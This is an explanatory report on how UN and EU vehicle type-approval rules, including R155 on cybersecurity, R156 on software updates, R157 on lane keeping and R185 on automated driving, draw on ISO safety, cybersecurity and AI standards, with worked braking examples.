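# How UN and EU vehicle rules use ISO road-vehicle safety standards, including those for AI

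## How vehicles are approved and where a voluntary standard can enter

Under type approval, an authority certifies that a type of vehicle meets the applicable rules before it is sold. The European Union relies on this system, as do Japan and many other countries. Many of the rules are UN Regulations, which governments adopt in Geneva at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The forum's working party on automated and connected vehicles, GRVA, drafts the rules on vehicle software. These include R155 on cybersecurity, R156 on software updates, R157 on automated lane keeping and R185 on automated driving systems.

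ISO, a federation of national standards bodies, publishes standards for developing safe vehicle electronics. In December 2024 it added a specification on artificial intelligence in vehicles. These documents are voluntary, but an authority that must judge whether a car's software is safe needs some measure of good engineering, and they are the obvious source. Their legal weight depends on the approval procedure and the wording of each rule.

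### Type approval, step by step

The legal basis for UN Regulations is a treaty known as the 1958 Agreement. Its current text, Revision 3, took effect in September 2017 (United Nations, 2016). A new Regulation needs a four-fifths majority of the parties present and voting, and it fails if more than a fifth of all parties then object within six months. A government can also stay in the treaty without applying a particular Regulation.

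A manufacturer starts by applying to a national approval authority, such as the KBA in Germany or the RDW in the Netherlands. It may file only one application for each vehicle type, and in only one country. The application contains a detailed description of the type, with drawings and diagrams. The authority reviews these documents and may ask for more if it gives reasons.

Before granting approval, the authority must also verify that the manufacturer can keep producing vehicles identical to the approved one. It does this by auditing the manufacturer's procedures and agreeing on a plan of production checks with the manufacturer. R155 and R156 also require audits of how the manufacturer handles cyber risk and software updates.

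A technical service, which is an organisation designated by the authority, then performs or supervises the tests. The authority selects the vehicle variant it expects to do worst. Simulation can replace a physical test only where the relevant Regulation allows it.

If the type passes, the authority issues a certificate and an approval number, which begins with a code for the country (E4 for the Netherlands). Every other party that applies the same Regulation must then admit the vehicle to its market, for the matters that Regulation covers, "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". For R157, the treaty record of the United Nations (2020) lists 57 such parties, including the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, so one authority's view of what makes good evidence can give a vehicle access to dozens of markets. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144*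 (2019), approvals under a list of UN Regulations also count as EU type approvals.

After issuing the certificate, the authority must review the production controls at least once every three years. The manufacturer must report any change to the recorded details of the type, and the authority decides whether to amend the approval, order further tests or require a new one. If another country finds that vehicles do not meet a Regulation's technical requirements, it alerts the authority that approved them. That authority has three months to get the problem fixed, with one possible extension of up to three more. If the problem remains, it must suspend or withdraw the approval. Other countries may ban sales in the meantime.

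### Self-certification and the 1998 Agreement

The United States does not approve vehicles before they are sold. Under a 1966 federal law, the manufacturer itself certifies that each vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which are binding regulations despite their name. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, buys vehicles already on sale and tests them, investigates defects and can order recalls. An ISO standard can still matter, but mostly later, when a manufacturer has to defend its engineering to an investigator or a court.

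The 1958 Agreement recognises self-certification as an alternative to type approval. *The 58 Agreement Questions and answers* (2015), from OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, points out that self-certifying countries could therefore join. The United States has not joined, but it belongs to a separate 1998 treaty, as do China, India, Canada, the EU and Japan.

Under the 1998 Agreement, WP.29 adopts global technical regulations by consensus. A party that votes for a regulation must begin the procedure for adopting it into national law, but does not guarantee that it will be adopted. The treaty does not provide for approvals that other countries could recognise, and each party enforces its national version in its own way. A manufacturer that builds to the same global regulation for two markets may therefore need approval from an authority in one and have to certify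 its vehicles itself in the other.

### The ISO documents

The ISO subcommittee that develops the vehicle safety standards is ISO/TC 22/SC 32 (SC 32). ISO lists 165 standards published by SC 32, whose work covers subjects from fuses and cables to cybersecurity. Japan's standards body provides the secretariat, and 38 national bodies are full members. Five of SC 32's documents matter most for the UN and EU rules on vehicle software.

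ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of the series, introduces "automotive safety integrity levels", grades of risk that determine which requirements a developer must meet. The second edition, of December 2018, is still current, but ISO is revising it. A draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026.

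ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. The standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), expressly excludes cyber threats and the faults covered by ISO 26262. ISO published the first edition in June 2022 and has listed it for revision since October 2025.

ISO/SAE 21434, developed jointly by ISO and the engineering society SAE International, sets requirements for managing cyber risk from a vehicle's concept to its decommissioning. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), the standard covers processes and does not prescribe particular tools. The first edition, published in August 2021, is current.

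ISO 24089, *Road vehicles — Software update engineering*, covers how organisations prepare, assemble and deploy software updates. It excludes the development of the vehicle functions themselves. ISO published the first edition in February 2023 and an amendment in 2024.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), first published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI elements such as a trained model. It says that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on process or product. It instead offers principles for building a safety argument for each project.

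"PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO uses when a market needs something before the experts are ready to agree on a full standard. ISO can approve one by a simple majority of the committee members voting. A full International Standard goes to a wider ballot and needs a larger majority, given in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 as 75% of the national bodies voting. After three years, ISO must turn a PAS into another kind of document, withdraw it, or extend it once for up to three more years.

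SOTIF followed this path, with ISO publishing a PAS in 2019 and replacing it with the full standard in 2022. The future of ISO/PAS 8800 is less clear. ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026, but two preliminary projects for successor documents have the status "abandon". Neither a PAS nor a full standard is binding by itself, but they differ in how much agreement they require and how long they last. Both differences matter to a regulator deciding whether to cite one.

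### One accident, five causes

An example makes the five documents easier to tell apart. EU law requires new cars and vans to have automatic emergency braking that detects obstacles and moving vehicles ahead. Suppose a car with this system drives towards a stopped lorry and does not brake.

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a radar breaking without the system detecting it. Engineers should foresee such failures and design the system to detect them and warn the driver or switch to another sensor. ISO 21448 applies when every part works but conditions such as glare from low sun blind the camera. Its users look for these conditions in advance and then improve the system or restrict its use.

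An attacker might instead have sent the braking computer a false signal that the road was clear, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. Or the brakes may have worked until last night, when the manufacturer sent out an update that was incompatible with this model's braking computer. ISO 24089 addresses that kind of mistake. A programming error in the new braking software would normally fall under ISO 26262 rather than ISO 24089, which does not cover how developers write vehicle functions.

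Finally, the camera may have delivered a clear picture that the AI model misread because its training set contained too few stopped lorries. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on datasets, which covers setting requirements for them, verifying them and maintaining them. The standard overlaps with ISO 21448 here, since a model that cannot recognise a lorry is also a system that is not good enough for the situation, but ISO/PAS 8800 adds the detail specific to AI. ISO notes in the introduction to ISO 21448 that such weaknesses are particularly relevant to machine learning.

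### Four ways a rule can use a standard

The 1958 Agreement calls for technical requirements that are "performance oriented wherever appropriate and not design-restrictive". A UN Regulation should therefore, where possible, state the required result and leave the method to the manufacturer. ISO's safety standards mostly cover methods, so they tend to enter the approval process when someone has to judge the evidence. They do so in four main ways.

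**A rule can require the standard outright.** The Agreement requires technical services that run tests in their own facilities to comply with ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, although they do not necessarily need formal accreditation. If a Regulation required manufacturers to follow a standard in this way, they could not use another method, however good it was. The main exception would be the Agreement's exemption for new technologies that are incompatible with a Regulation. To use it, the approval authority must submit tests showing at least equivalent safety, and four-fifths of the parties voting must agree. Until they do, the authority can grant only a provisional approval for its own territory, though other countries may choose to accept it.

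When a rule requires a standard outright, the edition it cites can also become outdated. The Agreement cites the 2005 edition of ISO/IEC 17025, which ISO replaced within three months of Revision 3 taking effect. Governments can update such a reference only through a formal amendment.

**A rule can require assessors to know the standard.** R157 does this for functional safety and SOTIF. The manufacturer is still free to work differently, but assessors have learned to look for certain analyses in a certain order, so a company with its own method should expect to explain how it addresses the same issues.

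**Official guidance can name the standard as suitable evidence.** Some UN Regulations have an interpretation document, which explains the requirements and gives examples of evidence without adding obligations. The one for R155 refers to ISO/SAE 21434. An approval authority has no basis for refusing an approval merely because the manufacturer used something else, but it must assess the alternative on its merits. If that requires a significant interpretation of the Regulation, the authority must consult its counterparts in other countries, give them fourteen days to reply and record the interpretation in the approval file. Other countries can request the information behind the decision. Approval based on an alternative is therefore likely to take longer and attract more scrutiny.

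**Authorities can accept the standard in practice as the state of the art**, meaning the level of care they expect from competent companies in the field, even if no legal text mentions it. ISO says that ISO/SAE 21434 is not legally mandatory but is "increasingly becoming a de facto requirement", citing regulatory pressure and industry expectations. ISO sells the standard, so it has an interest in saying so, though the reference in the R155 guidance lends the claim some support. A manufacturer that departs from such a standard breaks no rule, but expectations can differ between authorities or technical services, and it may learn what they are only during the assessment.

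### Why UN Regulations have no presumption of conformity

EU law on many other products, such as machinery and toys, gives standards a stronger role. The legislation sets general safety requirements, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to work out the technical detail. Once the Commission cites the resulting "harmonised standard" in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise. This is called a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer may still choose another method, but then it has to prove compliance without the presumption. An ISO standard has this effect only after a European body adopts it and the Commission cites it.

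The 1958 Agreement contains no comparable mechanism. It defines type approval as a declaration that an authority makes after carrying out the required verifications itself, and it gives nobody the power to publish a list of standards that create a presumption of conformity. There is a practical reason to leave it that way. Approvals bind every country that applies the Regulation, so with such a presumption, a new edition of an ISO standard could change what dozens of governments must accept without any vote among them.

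Under the Agreement, an authority "may also accept" a manufacturer's certificate to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, as satisfying the initial check on the manufacturer's production arrangements. The authority does not have to accept the certificate, which does not show that the vehicle itself meets the Regulation.

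## Cybersecurity and software updates: R155 and R156

R155 requires a manufacturer to have a certificate for its cyber security management system (CSMS), the processes by which it handles cyber risk, and an approval for each vehicle type. R156 likewise requires a certificate for the manufacturer's software update management system (SUMS) and an approval for each vehicle type. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guidance page from the UK approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, new types of car, bus, van and lorry in the EU have had to meet R155 since July 2022 and existing types since July 2024. Manufacturers can use ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 24089 as evidence, but neither Regulation requires them to follow an ISO standard.

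### The certificate for the manufacturer's processes

The current text of R155, *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), requires a CSMS that covers a vehicle type from development and production until the last vehicle of that type is off the road. The manufacturer must show that it has processes to identify, assess and treat risks, test vehicles, and detect and respond to attacks. It must deal with serious threats "within a reasonable timeframe", which R155 does not define in days or weeks. Monitoring must be continual and include cars that customers already own.

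To obtain the certificate, the manufacturer submits a signed declaration and documents describing the system. It must then demonstrate its processes "to the satisfaction of the Approval Authority or its Technical Service". The certificate is valid for at most three years. The authority can check the system at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements. A manufacturer that loses the certificate can also lose the vehicle approvals that depended on it. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report what its monitoring has found, including new attacks.

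### Approval of the vehicle type

For each vehicle type, the manufacturer carries out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers the vehicle's critical elements, how they interact and which outside systems they connect to. Annex 5 of R155 lists threats the manufacturer must consider, such as an intruder on its servers, an infected USB stick or an owner falsifying the mileage. The annex also lists mitigations, such as checking that messages sent to the vehicle are authentic. The manufacturer must implement those that are relevant to the risks it identifies, or another suitable measure where a listed one is irrelevant or insufficient.

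The authority or technical service checks the documents and then tests a vehicle to confirm that it has the documented measures. It tests only a sample, concentrating on the risks that the assessment rated as high, so an underestimated risk may go untested. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored a threat in the annex, did not take proportionate measures against a risk it had identified, did too little testing or supplied too little information.

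None of these requirements prescribes an ISO standard. The closest they come is a rule that cryptographic modules must be "in line with consensus standards", but R155 does not list any, and a manufacturer may depart from them if it justifies this. ISO/SAE 21434 appears only in a footnote to paragraph 5.3.1(a), which requires authorities and technical services to employ people with cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment. The footnote reads: "E.g. ISO 26262-2018, ISO/PAS 21448, ISO/SAE 21434."

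These are examples of what assessors should know, and they place no duty on manufacturers. One of them is out of date. Even in the version of R155 that took effect in January 2025, the footnote cites ISO/PAS 21448 rather than the full standard that replaced it.

### How the guidance connects R155 to ISO/SAE 21434

The interpretation document for R155 provides the regulation's practical link to ISO/SAE 21434. WP.29 endorsed the first version in November 2020, according to the regulatory database entry *Proposal for Interpretation Documents for UN Regulation No. 155* from GlobalAutoRegs. ISO/SAE 21434 was still a draft then, and its clause numbers changed before publication. In January 2022, the suppliers' association CLEPA proposed corrections, which GRVA accepted, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155*. WP.29 adopted the updated guidance that June.

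Italy's approval authority, the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, reproduced the 2022 guidance in its assessment criteria, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022). The table below shows some of the links. In the standard's numbering, "RQ" marks a requirement and "RC" a recommendation.

| R155 paragraph | What the manufacturer must show | Matching parts of ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|
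| 7.2.2.1(a) | The CSMS covers development | Clauses 9, 10 and 11 |
| 7.2.2.1(b) | The CSMS covers production | Clause 12 |
| 7.2.2.1(c) | The CSMS covers the years after production | Clauses 8, 13 and 14 |
| 7.2.2.2(b) | A process for identifying risks | RQ-15-01, RQ-15-02, RQ-15-03, RQ-15-08 |
| 7.2.2.5 | Management of supplier risk | RQ-06-10, RQ-07-04, RC-07-05 |
| 7.3.3 | A risk assessment of the vehicle type | Clause 15 and the resulting documents |

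The guidance treats ISO/SAE 21434 as optional throughout. The standard "can be used as the basis for evidencing and evaluating" a requirement, and the guidance also mentions others, such as the ISO 27000 series on information security. Still, a manufacturer that organises its files by the clauses of ISO/SAE 21434 makes it easier for the auditor to work through the requirements of R155.

WP.29 revised the guidance again in June 2023, adding the results of workshops where approval authorities had discussed how to apply R155 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2022). The working group had also proposed updated references to standards, including ISO/PAS 5112 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2023). ISO/PAS 5112 gives guidance on auditing cybersecurity engineering. It is mainly useful to the authority, which has to plan audits and find competent auditors, and it adds no engineering requirements for the manufacturer.

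### Supplier risk, from legal text to audit

Paragraph 7.2.2.5 of R155 requires a manufacturer to demonstrate how its cybersecurity management system will manage its dependence on suppliers, service providers and its own sub-organisations. For example, a manufacturer might buy a telematics unit, which connects a car to the mobile network, from a supplier that gets some of the software from a subcontractor. The paragraph does not specify a contract, a certificate or a standard.

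The guidance cites three provisions of ISO/SAE 21434, two of them in clause 7. The Vehicle Certification Agency explains that this clause covers agreements between manufacturers and suppliers and how they align their responsibilities. The manufacturer could show the auditor its contract with the supplier, their procedure for sharing information about new risks, and an explanation of how its risk assessment includes the unit. It could also show the supplier's certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security, or under TISAX, the car industry's scheme for assessing information security.

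An Italian auditor will fail a manufacturer if the relevant contracts lack cybersecurity requirements. Full compliance is much harder. Under the criteria of the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, the manufacturer needs "a deep understanding of its supply chain", including subcontractors, and should consider matters such as a supplier's partnerships and nationality. It must also account for well-resourced attackers who subvert the supply chain. However, according to the same guidance, manufacturers may find it difficult to impose binding requirements beyond their suppliers' own suppliers. For example, a manufacturer can have its supplier pass the requirements on to a subcontractor, but may be unable to bind a company that wrote code for that subcontractor.

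Following clause 7 gives the manufacturer a clear division of work, but it does not prove that the supplier did its share or that the telematics unit can withstand an attack. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not prove this either, because it covers how the supplier protects information. The authority has to look for proof at the second stage, when the manufacturer must identify and manage the supplier risks of the particular vehicle type. Even then, the technical service might not test the unit if the manufacturer rated its risk as low.

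Another gap in paragraph 7.2.2.5 is that its rule on suppliers does not cover companies that run fleets of automated vehicles, because they are the manufacturer's customers. Someone who hacked such a company might be able to send commands to the vehicles. The UK raised this in April 2026 and proposed addressing it in Annex 5, according to papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs.

### Software updates: R156 and ISO 24089

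R156 matches its ISO counterpart less closely than R155 does. The Vehicle Certification Agency considers that R155 "can be closely mapped" to ISO/SAE 21434, but describes ISO 24089 only as the "closest applicable standard" to R156. The first R156 guidance dates from 2021, two years before ISO 24089 was published. An April 2026 proposal to revise that guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), refers to ISO 24089:2023 as support and keeps the guidance non-mandatory.

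R156 calls for a sound process for software updates, and ISO 24089 can serve as evidence of one. It also addresses the legal question of whether an update changes anything that an authority approved. The Regulation keeps track of the answer with a software identification number called the RXSWIN. The "X" stands for the number of a UN Regulation.

UL, a testing and certification company, explains the RXSWIN using R79, the steering Regulation. The first part of the identifier refers to R79, and the second identifies a version of the manufacturer's steering software. If a change to that software requires a new or extended R79 approval, the manufacturer must also change the RXSWIN. An inspector can then check whether an approval covers the software in a particular car.

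A company could follow ISO 24089 perfectly and know exactly which software is in every car it has sold, but its internal version numbers would not link that software to a legal approval. The standard can help only with record-keeping, which makes it easier to assign the RXSWIN correctly.

In November 2025, WP.29 adopted the 01 series of amendments to R156, with 42 of the 43 parties present voting in favour, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The amendments make the RXSWIN identifier mandatory for software updates after a vehicle's registration, according to another entry on the site.

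Governments are still settling the details. If a car does not store its RXSWIN, the manufacturer must declare the software versions to the authority instead. On 20 November 2026, Japan proposed that anyone reading the software version from such a car should be able to trace it to the right RXSWIN, according to working papers on GlobalAutoRegs.

France has proposed adding provisions on software identification to more than a dozen other UN Regulations, including those on braking and steering. OICA, the manufacturers' association, doubts that this would add much and has warned of circular references to R156, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) records. France replied that WP.29 had requested the work.

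### How national authorities assess manufacturers

The UK authority's audits include interviews as well as document checks. The authority advises suppliers to consult the manufacturers they supply, because security requirements can differ between manufacturers. Only vehicle manufacturers, not their suppliers, can obtain R155 approval.

In Italy, auditors score each of the fourteen items on the CSMS checklist 2, 1 or 0, under 2022 criteria from the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili. A manufacturer passes with an average of at least 1.7 and no zeros, which means it can score 1 on no more than four items. With an average between 1.4 and 1.7 and no zeros, it must make corrections and undergo another audit. It fails if its average is lower or it scores any zeros. The vehicle type also needs an average of 1.7 with no zeros, as well as satisfactory physical tests.

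Italy does not require any certificate, including one for ISO/SAE 21434, before the audit. The lead assessor and the cybersecurity expert must take at least 40 hours of training on R155 and ISO/SAE 21434, though R155 itself names the standard only as an example of relevant knowledge. Italy audits certified manufacturers at least once every twelve months.

India's national standard on vehicle cybersecurity, AIS 189, has requirements that largely match those of R155. ICAT, one of the country's test agencies, describes the standards cited in its *Interpretation manual for AIS 189* (2024) as "examples, not mandatory". It expects to see documents that the company uses in its regular work and does not accept ones written specially for certification.

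The manual draws on the first UN guidance and on Japanese manuals from January 2021, and it still uses the draft numbering of ISO/SAE 21434. For identifying risks, for example, it refers to requirements in clause 8. In the published standard, clause 8 covers continual activities such as monitoring, and the methods for analysing threats are in clause 15. ICAT warns that the numbers may change, but manufacturers using the manual with the published standard will still have to work out which requirements its references correspond to.

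China has its own mandatory standards, GB 44495 on vehicle cybersecurity and GB 44496 on software updates, which it issued in 2024 and began applying in January 2026. Like the UN Regulations, they require management systems, but they also contain technical requirements and test methods for the vehicle. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that an R155 approval and a file based on ISO/SAE 21434 will be enough in China.

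### No common pass mark

An R155 approval is valid in every country that applies the Regulation, but Hellstern, Langhanki and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cyber Security Approval Criteria* that authorities have no shared criteria for assessing the product itself. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the manufacturer assesses its own risks and chooses measures to match. Two manufacturers that fit the same telematics unit could rate the same threat differently and protect against it to different degrees, yet both follow the standard. Hellstern and colleagues look for firmer criteria in the Common Criteria (ISO 15408), a standard for evaluating the security of IT products.

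Italy's scores make audits more consistent within Italy, but an average of 1.7 measures how well a manufacturer meets the checklist and is only weak evidence of how hard its cars are to hack.

Paragraphs 5.3.2 to 5.3.7 of R155 address the differences between authorities. Before an authority grants its first approval, it must upload its assessment methods and criteria to DETA, a secure UN database, at least 14 days in advance. The upload must be detailed enough for others to understand the minimum performance the authority expects for each requirement. Other authorities have 14 days to comment. If the authority cannot take their comments into account, GRVA must agree on a common interpretation, which all authorities must then follow. The same procedure applies whenever an authority updates its criteria.

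Authorities must also upload each approval within 14 days of granting it, and other governments can study it and challenge the result.

This procedure gives the guidance more force than its non-mandatory status suggests, because a common interpretation reached this way goes into the interpretation document and binds the authorities. If that interpretation relied on a clause of ISO/SAE 21434, the clause would carry far more weight than an ordinary example of evidence. But the procedure depends on authorities noticing their differences and objecting to them. It can also bring their criteria closer together without setting a measurable level of security that every vehicle must reach.

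A dispute in 2026 showed that the differences still matter. Germany reported problems with assessment and enforcement in a case where one authority had issued the CSMS certificate and another the vehicle approval. In May, Germany, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed requiring the same authority to issue both, under R156 as well as R155. Industry associations objected that a manufacturer working with several authorities would need several approvals of the same management system. They suggested letting authorities agree to use each other's certificates. The working group discussed the issue on 3 September without reaching consensus, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

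GRVA did agree later that month on how to treat vehicles that another company modifies after approval, such as a van converted into an ambulance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), the new guidance requires a new approval for a modification relevant to cybersecurity unless the manufacturer provides clear evidence that the original approval remains valid. The guidance and an accompanying amendment to R155, draft Supplement 4, go to WP.29 in March 2027.

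The UK is also developing a proposal to let makers of some electronic components obtain R155 approval themselves. At first, it would cover only components that draw power from the vehicle or read data through an approved interface. The telematics unit in the earlier example would probably not qualify, because it also sends data into the car.

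## Automated driving: how R157, R185 and national rules use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

R157 was the first UN Regulation on cars that drive themselves in traffic. It covers automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), which steer, accelerate and brake while the driver does something else. Drivers may use them only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, but amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h.

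A test track cannot reproduce everything a car might meet at that speed, so R157 also requires an audit of how the manufacturer designed the system. Annex 4 contains the rules for this audit, and one of its paragraphs names ISO 26262 and the predecessor of ISO 21448.

### What the manufacturer must show

Under Annex 4 of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the system must be free of unreasonable risk, meaning it must not increase overall risk compared with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The manufacturer must address functional safety and "operational safety", which is the regulation's term for SOTIF, the subject of ISO 21448. Operational safety concerns hazards that arise without any fault, such as a missed detection, fog or a foreseeable mistake by the driver.

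The manufacturer first analyses the hazards and risks at the level of the whole vehicle. It then works through the system both from possible hazards to the design and from the design to possible hazards. R157 suggests some common methods, such as fault tree analysis, which traces a hazard back to the failures that could cause it, but it allows any similar process. The manufacturer must also explain its safety concept, which is the set of measures that keep the car safe with and without faults. These measures might include a backup system or switching off automated driving when something fails.

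The audit also covers the company's safety management system, which is its processes for keeping the product safe from design to decommissioning. The company's functional safety and cybersecurity departments must communicate effectively. The company must monitor crashes that the automated driving system causes, report critical incidents to the authority and arrange regular independent internal audits. It also needs contracts or other arrangements to ensure that suppliers manage safety properly.

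The authority spot-checks selected hazards rather than repeating all this work. It checks whether the manufacturer's argument is logical and whether the car contains the measures described. The detailed analysis can stay at the manufacturer's premises, but the authority must be able to inspect it there.

Finally, the authority tests how the system reacts to a fault by feeding in a signal that imitates a failure inside one unit, such as a sensor. It must do this for at least one unit, but it is not allowed to test several units failing at once. For combinations of failures, approval therefore depends on the manufacturer's analysis. ISO 26262 helps with this analysis because, for the most critical functions, it requires developers to consider certain pairs of faults, such as a broken sensor and a broken monitor that should have detected it.

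### Assessors must know the standards, but manufacturers need not follow them

Paragraph 7 of Annex 4 requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262-2018 and ISO/PAS 21448, and to be able to make the link with cybersecurity under R155 and ISO/SAE 21434. They should have qualifications or training records to prove this competence. The paragraph places no duty on the manufacturer.

As in R155, the reference to ISO/PAS 21448 was already out of date when the 2023 text took effect. In September 2026, GRVA adopted further amendments to R157, which concern safety management and the use of ALKS in more than one territory. The summary on GlobalAutoRegs lists no change to the standards that assessors must know.

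Following ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 produces much of the evidence for Annex 4 but does not ensure compliance with R157, which also has requirements that neither standard covers. For example, the system must obey the traffic rules of the country it is driving in and bring the car to a stop if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. It must also pass track and road tests, which the manufacturer cannot replace with simulation. R157 also requires a comparison with manual driving, whereas ISO 21448 leaves the manufacturer to choose and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk.

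Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, similarly treat conformity with industry safety standards as one of several conditions for acceptable safety in automated vehicles generally. Other conditions include avoiding negligent driving and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people.

### An example: unintended hard braking at 130 km/h

Suppose a car with ALKS is travelling at 130 km/h on a clear motorway and suddenly brakes with full force. ISO 26262 rates such a hazard on three scales. A manufacturer could reasonably choose these ratings:

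| Factor | Scale | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0 to S3 | S3 | A crash from behind could kill someone |
| Exposure | E0 to E4 | E4 | Cars often have traffic close behind them on motorways |
| Controllability | C0 to C3 | C3 | Neither driver is likely to have time to prevent the crash |

A rough calculation supports the ratings for severity and controllability. Suppose the next car is one second behind, which is 36 metres at this speed. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, at 9 m/s². When the second car starts braking, the first is 13.5 m/s (49 km/h) slower and the gap has shrunk to 26 metres. The second car hits the first about two seconds later, at that same speed difference.

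ISO 26262 combines the ratings in a table that is equivalent to adding them. Here, 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives ASIL D, the highest integrity level. A total of 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. If the manufacturer argued that other cars follow this closely less often, it could choose E3 instead of E4 and get ASIL C. An assessor would therefore want to see the reasons for each rating.

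The manufacturer then sets a safety goal, such as "the system must not brake hard without a reason", and applies the ASIL D requirements to the parts this goal depends on. For random hardware failures, the usual target is less than one violation of the goal per 100 million hours of operation. The manufacturer could, for example, use two independent computers and allow full braking only if both agree.

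The manufacturer could not limit the system to gentle braking, because R157 requires the system to avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely. R157 defines an imminent collision risk as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid.

A second computer is little help if both work perfectly but mistake the shadow of a bridge for a lorry, so the manufacturer also needs SOTIF evidence. Following ISO 21448, it would look for conditions that could trigger false braking, test the system in them and then drive enough to find conditions that nobody had thought of. This driving can be very expensive. To show with 95% confidence that false hard braking happens less than once in 10 million kilometres, test cars would have to drive about 30 million kilometres without a single case.

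Even then, the file would lack the comparison with manual driving. R157 requires evidence that the system will not increase risk overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. An ASIL shows neither. The manufacturer could find out how often human drivers brake hard for no reason on similar roads and how often this causes a crash. If its system did worse, the system might still meet the overall target by preventing other kinds of crash, but the manufacturer would struggle to justify the result for this scenario.

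For some scenarios, R157 describes the careful driver in numbers. In one of its two models, the driver has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s². Suppose an ALKS car is travelling at 130 km/h when another car pulls in front of it at 100 km/h. The ALKS car gets 6.25 metres closer during the reaction time and another 5.8 metres closer while braking to 100 km/h. The modelled driver therefore brakes as hard as possible if the gap is less than about 12 metres. If the modelled driver would still crash, R157 classes the collision as unpreventable. Otherwise, the ALKS is expected to avoid it.

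At gaps of more than about 15 metres, the same model brakes at no more than 4 m/s². A manufacturer could use such figures to help show when hard braking is justified and when it results from a malfunction or a misjudgement.

The authority might choose this hazard for a spot check and feed a false obstacle signal into the system on a test track. If it chose other hazards and another unit, perhaps nobody outside the company would examine the braking analysis in detail.

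### R185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

R157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted broader rules for automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task while they are active. It adopted them as R185 under the 1958 Agreement and as Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) under the 1998 Agreement. R185 applies to cars, buses, vans, lorries and some lighter vehicles.

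R185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, which started the six-month period for objections. Blocking R185 would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties. That is unlikely, since CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the parties that voted in June were unanimous. The secretary of GRVA expects R185 to enter into force in January 2027.

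GTR 26 still has to go through each country's own procedure. A country that decides it cannot adopt the text must notify WP.29 in writing and give the reason, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator.

Both texts rely more on four other elements than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to UN News (2026) and session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

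R157 already requires an audited safety management system, but the new rules make it a larger part of the assessment. It must cover the whole life cycle of the ADS.

The manufacturer has to produce a **safety case**, which makes explicit claims about safety and supports them with arguments and evidence. In the braking example, it might claim that the car does not brake hard without a reason. The ASIL analysis, the SOTIF tests and the data from millions of kilometres of driving would all be evidence for that claim. The manufacturer can therefore readily use its work under the ISO standards in the safety case, but it still has to explain why that work is enough to support the claims.

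Manufacturers can combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, but they must show that the results are reliable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, complained that the draft went too far. Some of the draft's simulation requirements covered the qualifications of individual staff.

In-service monitoring and reporting requires the manufacturer to keep collecting evidence after it sells the vehicles. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the draft of GTR 26 used medical attention and towing as thresholds for reporting an incident. Under those thresholds, a manufacturer might not have to report a false braking event that nearly caused a crash.

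Near-crashes can still provide an early warning. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested simple measures of danger on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Overall, an ADS must still drive at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the draft did not define this level or explain how to measure it. It would prefer objective measures and acceptance criteria for specific driving scenarios. The problem is real, since two manufacturers could choose different benchmarks and both claim to meet the requirement, though the Alliance's members also have an interest in rules that are easy to certify against.

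A proposed text for the guidance would leave this choice to manufacturers, as long as they explain their approach. They could, for example, compare the ADS with a model of a driver or assess its behaviour directly. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the text does not treat any approach as better than another. Authorities would therefore have to judge the benchmark a manufacturer chooses as well as the result.

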